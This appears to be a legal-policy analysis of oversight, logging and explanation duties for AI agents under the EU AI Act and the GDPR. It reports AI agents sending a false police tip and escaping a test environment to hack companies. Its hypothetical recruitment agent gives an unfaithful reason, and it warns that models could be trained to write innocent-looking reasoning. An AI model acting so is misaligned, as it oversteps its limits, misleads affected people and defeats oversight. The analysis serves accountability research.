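Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the provider must supply it in a form that enables them, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

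- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias, the Act's term for a tendency towards over-reliance
- interpret the output correctly, using the tools available
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state.

A chain of thought or reasoning summary could be one of the interpretation tools, but the article sets no standard for its faithfulness. A provider might therefore rely on a fluent summary that makes people more confident without helping them find errors. The requirement to stop in a safe state is more specific, and it is difficult to meet with an agent. If someone presses the stop button after a recruitment agent has sent 40 of its 100 rejection emails, 40 people have still received a rejection. A better design would hold all the emails until a person had reviewed the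 list.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal effect of naming automation bias in the Act and how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for reducing it. The provider must enable people to stay aware of the bias, but this is a weak requirement, because a warning above the approval button might satisfy it even if reviewers still approved nearly everything.

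The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires the deployer to follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A deployer with reason to think the system presents a risk must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. A deployer that uses an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people must also tell those people that it is using the system.

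The deployer must keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, but only if they are "under their control". A log held solely by the company that supplies the model may fall outside this duty. If agents exchange encrypted messages, the deployer may be able to keep the files without being able to read them.

| Article | Who owes the duty, and to whom | Chain of thought or summary | Action log | Confidence score |
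|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12: logs | The provider must build in logging | Not required, and no substitute for a log | Probably enough if it covers the relevant events | Not required |
| 13: information | Provider to deployer | May help, but cannot replace the instructions | The instructions must explain how to collect and read it | Not required, but needs explaining if shown |
| 14: oversight | Provider to deployer, for the people who oversee the system | May help them interpret the output | Helps them monitor it | May help, but cannot replace the power to override |
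| 26: use | Deployer, partly to authorities and the people affected | No duty to show it | The deployer must keep logs it controls | Not required |
| 86: explanation | Deployer to the affected person | Not enough if it omits or misstates the main elements | Evidence for an explanation, but not an explanation | Not enough |

The last three columns are interpretations of the wording, and courts may read some of these duties more strictly.

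### What the person affected can ask for

A recruiter supervising an AI agent needs different information from an applicant the agent rejects. The recruiter has to decide whether to accept the rejection, perhaps within a minute. The applicant has already been rejected and wants to know whether to challenge the decision.

The European Commission's text of *Article 86* gives the applicant a right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to most Annex III uses when the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) argues that the information must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. A raw chain of thought would meet that standard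 poorly, because the applicant would have to find the important sentence and guess whether it was true.

Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, so it keeps its original starting date of 2 August 2026. But it may have little effect before December 2027, because the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk does not apply until then. The exemption for systems already on the market also seems broad enough to cover Article 86.

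Applicants may already have a similar right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, when a significant decision about them is made solely by automated means. The EU's Court of Justice explained the scope of this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her as not creditworthy enough.

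The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach that result. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

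For language-model agents, the word "actually" brings the judgment close to requiring faithfulness, because an explanation that merely sounds reasonable does not describe the principles actually applied. The Court's suggestion about changing the data resembles a hint test, and a company could produce that kind of explanation without seeing the chain of thought.

An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it overlaps with the GDPR right and covers only high-risk systems. The two rights do overlap, and Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. But Article 86 should still help when a person makes the final decision with an agent's advice, an arrangement many employers will use, because the GDPR right may not cover those decisions if the person's involvement is genuine.

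### Official guidance on agents

ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), a law firm's note, reports that the Commission considers agents fully covered by the Act, although the Act doesn't define them. The Commission describes its views on agents as "only preliminary at this stage". It adds that a model's autonomy and use of tools can help decide whether its provider has extra duties to manage large-scale risks. Those duties concern the model's safety and do not improve what the operator is shown.

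The Commission also published draft guidelines in May 2026 on which systems are high-risk. *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says these are not strictly binding but will influence regulators. The amended Act provides for further guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 and on Article 26. Those guidelines would be the natural place to say whether a reasoning summary counts as an interpretation tool.

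In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has studied whether companies know how to monitor AI systems after release. Its report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It describes validated methods and best practices as "nascent". Workshop participants wanted trusted standards and often did not know what to measure or what to do when a monitor flagged something unusual.

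Rao and colleagues also list poor visibility into models' reasoning and agents' unexpected activity among the gaps. Companies cannot always solve this by sharing more records, because activity logs can contain personal data that they may not legally share without consent. Gauci (2026), in *Monitoring AI Systems In Production*, compares these findings with the AI Act and sees a gap between what regulators expect and what companies can do. He goes too far in saying that no validated methods exist, but the gap is a serious problem for deployers because Article 26 will require them to monitor systems before anyone has agreed on how to do it well.

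Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a framework specifically for agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's powers in advance and choose checkpoints at which a person must approve its actions, especially irreversible ones. This advice fits agents better than the AI Act's general wording, but neither the framework nor the NIST report is binding. Only the AI Act, once its obligations apply, and the GDPR, as the Court interprets it, create legal duties.

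### A job applicant gets the wrong reason

Suppose that in 2028, an employer adapts the rebooking agent to screen 300 job applications. The agent rejects an applicant and writes, "Other candidates have more project management experience." That is true, but the agent would probably have shortlisted her if she had not taken two years off work to care for a child. A recruiter reads the sentence and approves the rejection after 12 seconds.

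The employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system when it turns a travel agent into a recruitment system, and must then meet the requirements on logging, information and oversight itself. The original developer would normally have to supply documents and technical access, but under the 2026 amendments it has no such duty if it clearly specified that customers were not to change its product into a high-risk system.

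With good records, the employer could prove which application the agent read, what it recommended, what the recruiter saw and when the recruiter approved it. It could also show that the recruiter had training and the power to overrule the agent. The employer would need more than an organisation chart to show this, as IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out. Better evidence is a named reviewer with defined authority, rules for when to intervene, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

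The employer could not prove from those records that the lack of project experience caused the rejection, or that the employment gap had no effect. It would also be difficult to show that the recruiter judged the application independently in 12 seconds. If the review was only a formality, the applicant could argue that the agent made the decision and that the GDPR right applies.

This uncertainty can hurt the employer as well as the applicant. Under EU law on sex discrimination at work, once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. The agent's explanation would not prove this, because experiments have found that such explanations can omit what changed an answer. Giving the explanation to the applicant would not reliably satisfy Article 86 either. She might spend her appeal defending her project experience without learning that the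 gap mattered.

Reruns would provide better evidence. Suppose the agent rejects the same application in 18 of 20 runs with the gap and in 6 of 20 without it. The gap clearly has a large effect on how often the agent rejects the application, though nobody can be certain what caused the original rejection. If the figures were 18 and 17, the employer would have some evidence in its favour, but 20 runs of each version could miss a smaller effect.

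The employer can run this test only if it still has the application, the instructions and the same version of the model. The minimum period for keeping logs is six months, but an applicant might complain after that. The developer might also have withdrawn the model by then.

### Does accountability depend on readable reasoning?

Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter argue that it does. Advances in capability "cannot come at the expense of AI scrutability", according to the subtitle of Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, O'Keefe and Winter cite incidents in which Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini escaped a test environment and hacked several companies.

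Investigators of such incidents need to know why the agent acted as it did, as well as what it did. A false tip might result from a badly configured test, a carelessly written instruction, or a model that tends to ignore limits. In each case, different people would be at fault and different changes would prevent a repeat. If nobody can tell these causes apart, the company can blame the model's unpredictability, or the blame may fall on the employee who approved the last step.

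The best argument against requiring readable reasoning is that courts have never had direct access to people's thoughts. Human recruiters also give incomplete or false reasons, and courts judge them by their documents, conduct and pattern of decisions. Lawmakers could hold a company liable for the harm its agents cause, whatever the agents' reasoning. This would give the company a strong incentive to test them. Requiring readable reasoning might also backfire if developers responded by training models to write innocent-looking text.

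This reply works well for the employer with 300 applicants, because reruns and rejection rates can expose a bias that appears in none of the explanations. It is weaker for a single unusual action, or for a failed attempt that left no harm to compensate. The reasoning may then be the only early evidence of what went wrong, even if investigators cannot fully trust it.

The rejected applicant would gain more from a rule that made it possible to rerun the agent than from one that required the employer to show the agent's reasons. The first rule would require the employer to keep the inputs and settings, and the developer to keep the old model available for as long as an applicant could bring a claim.
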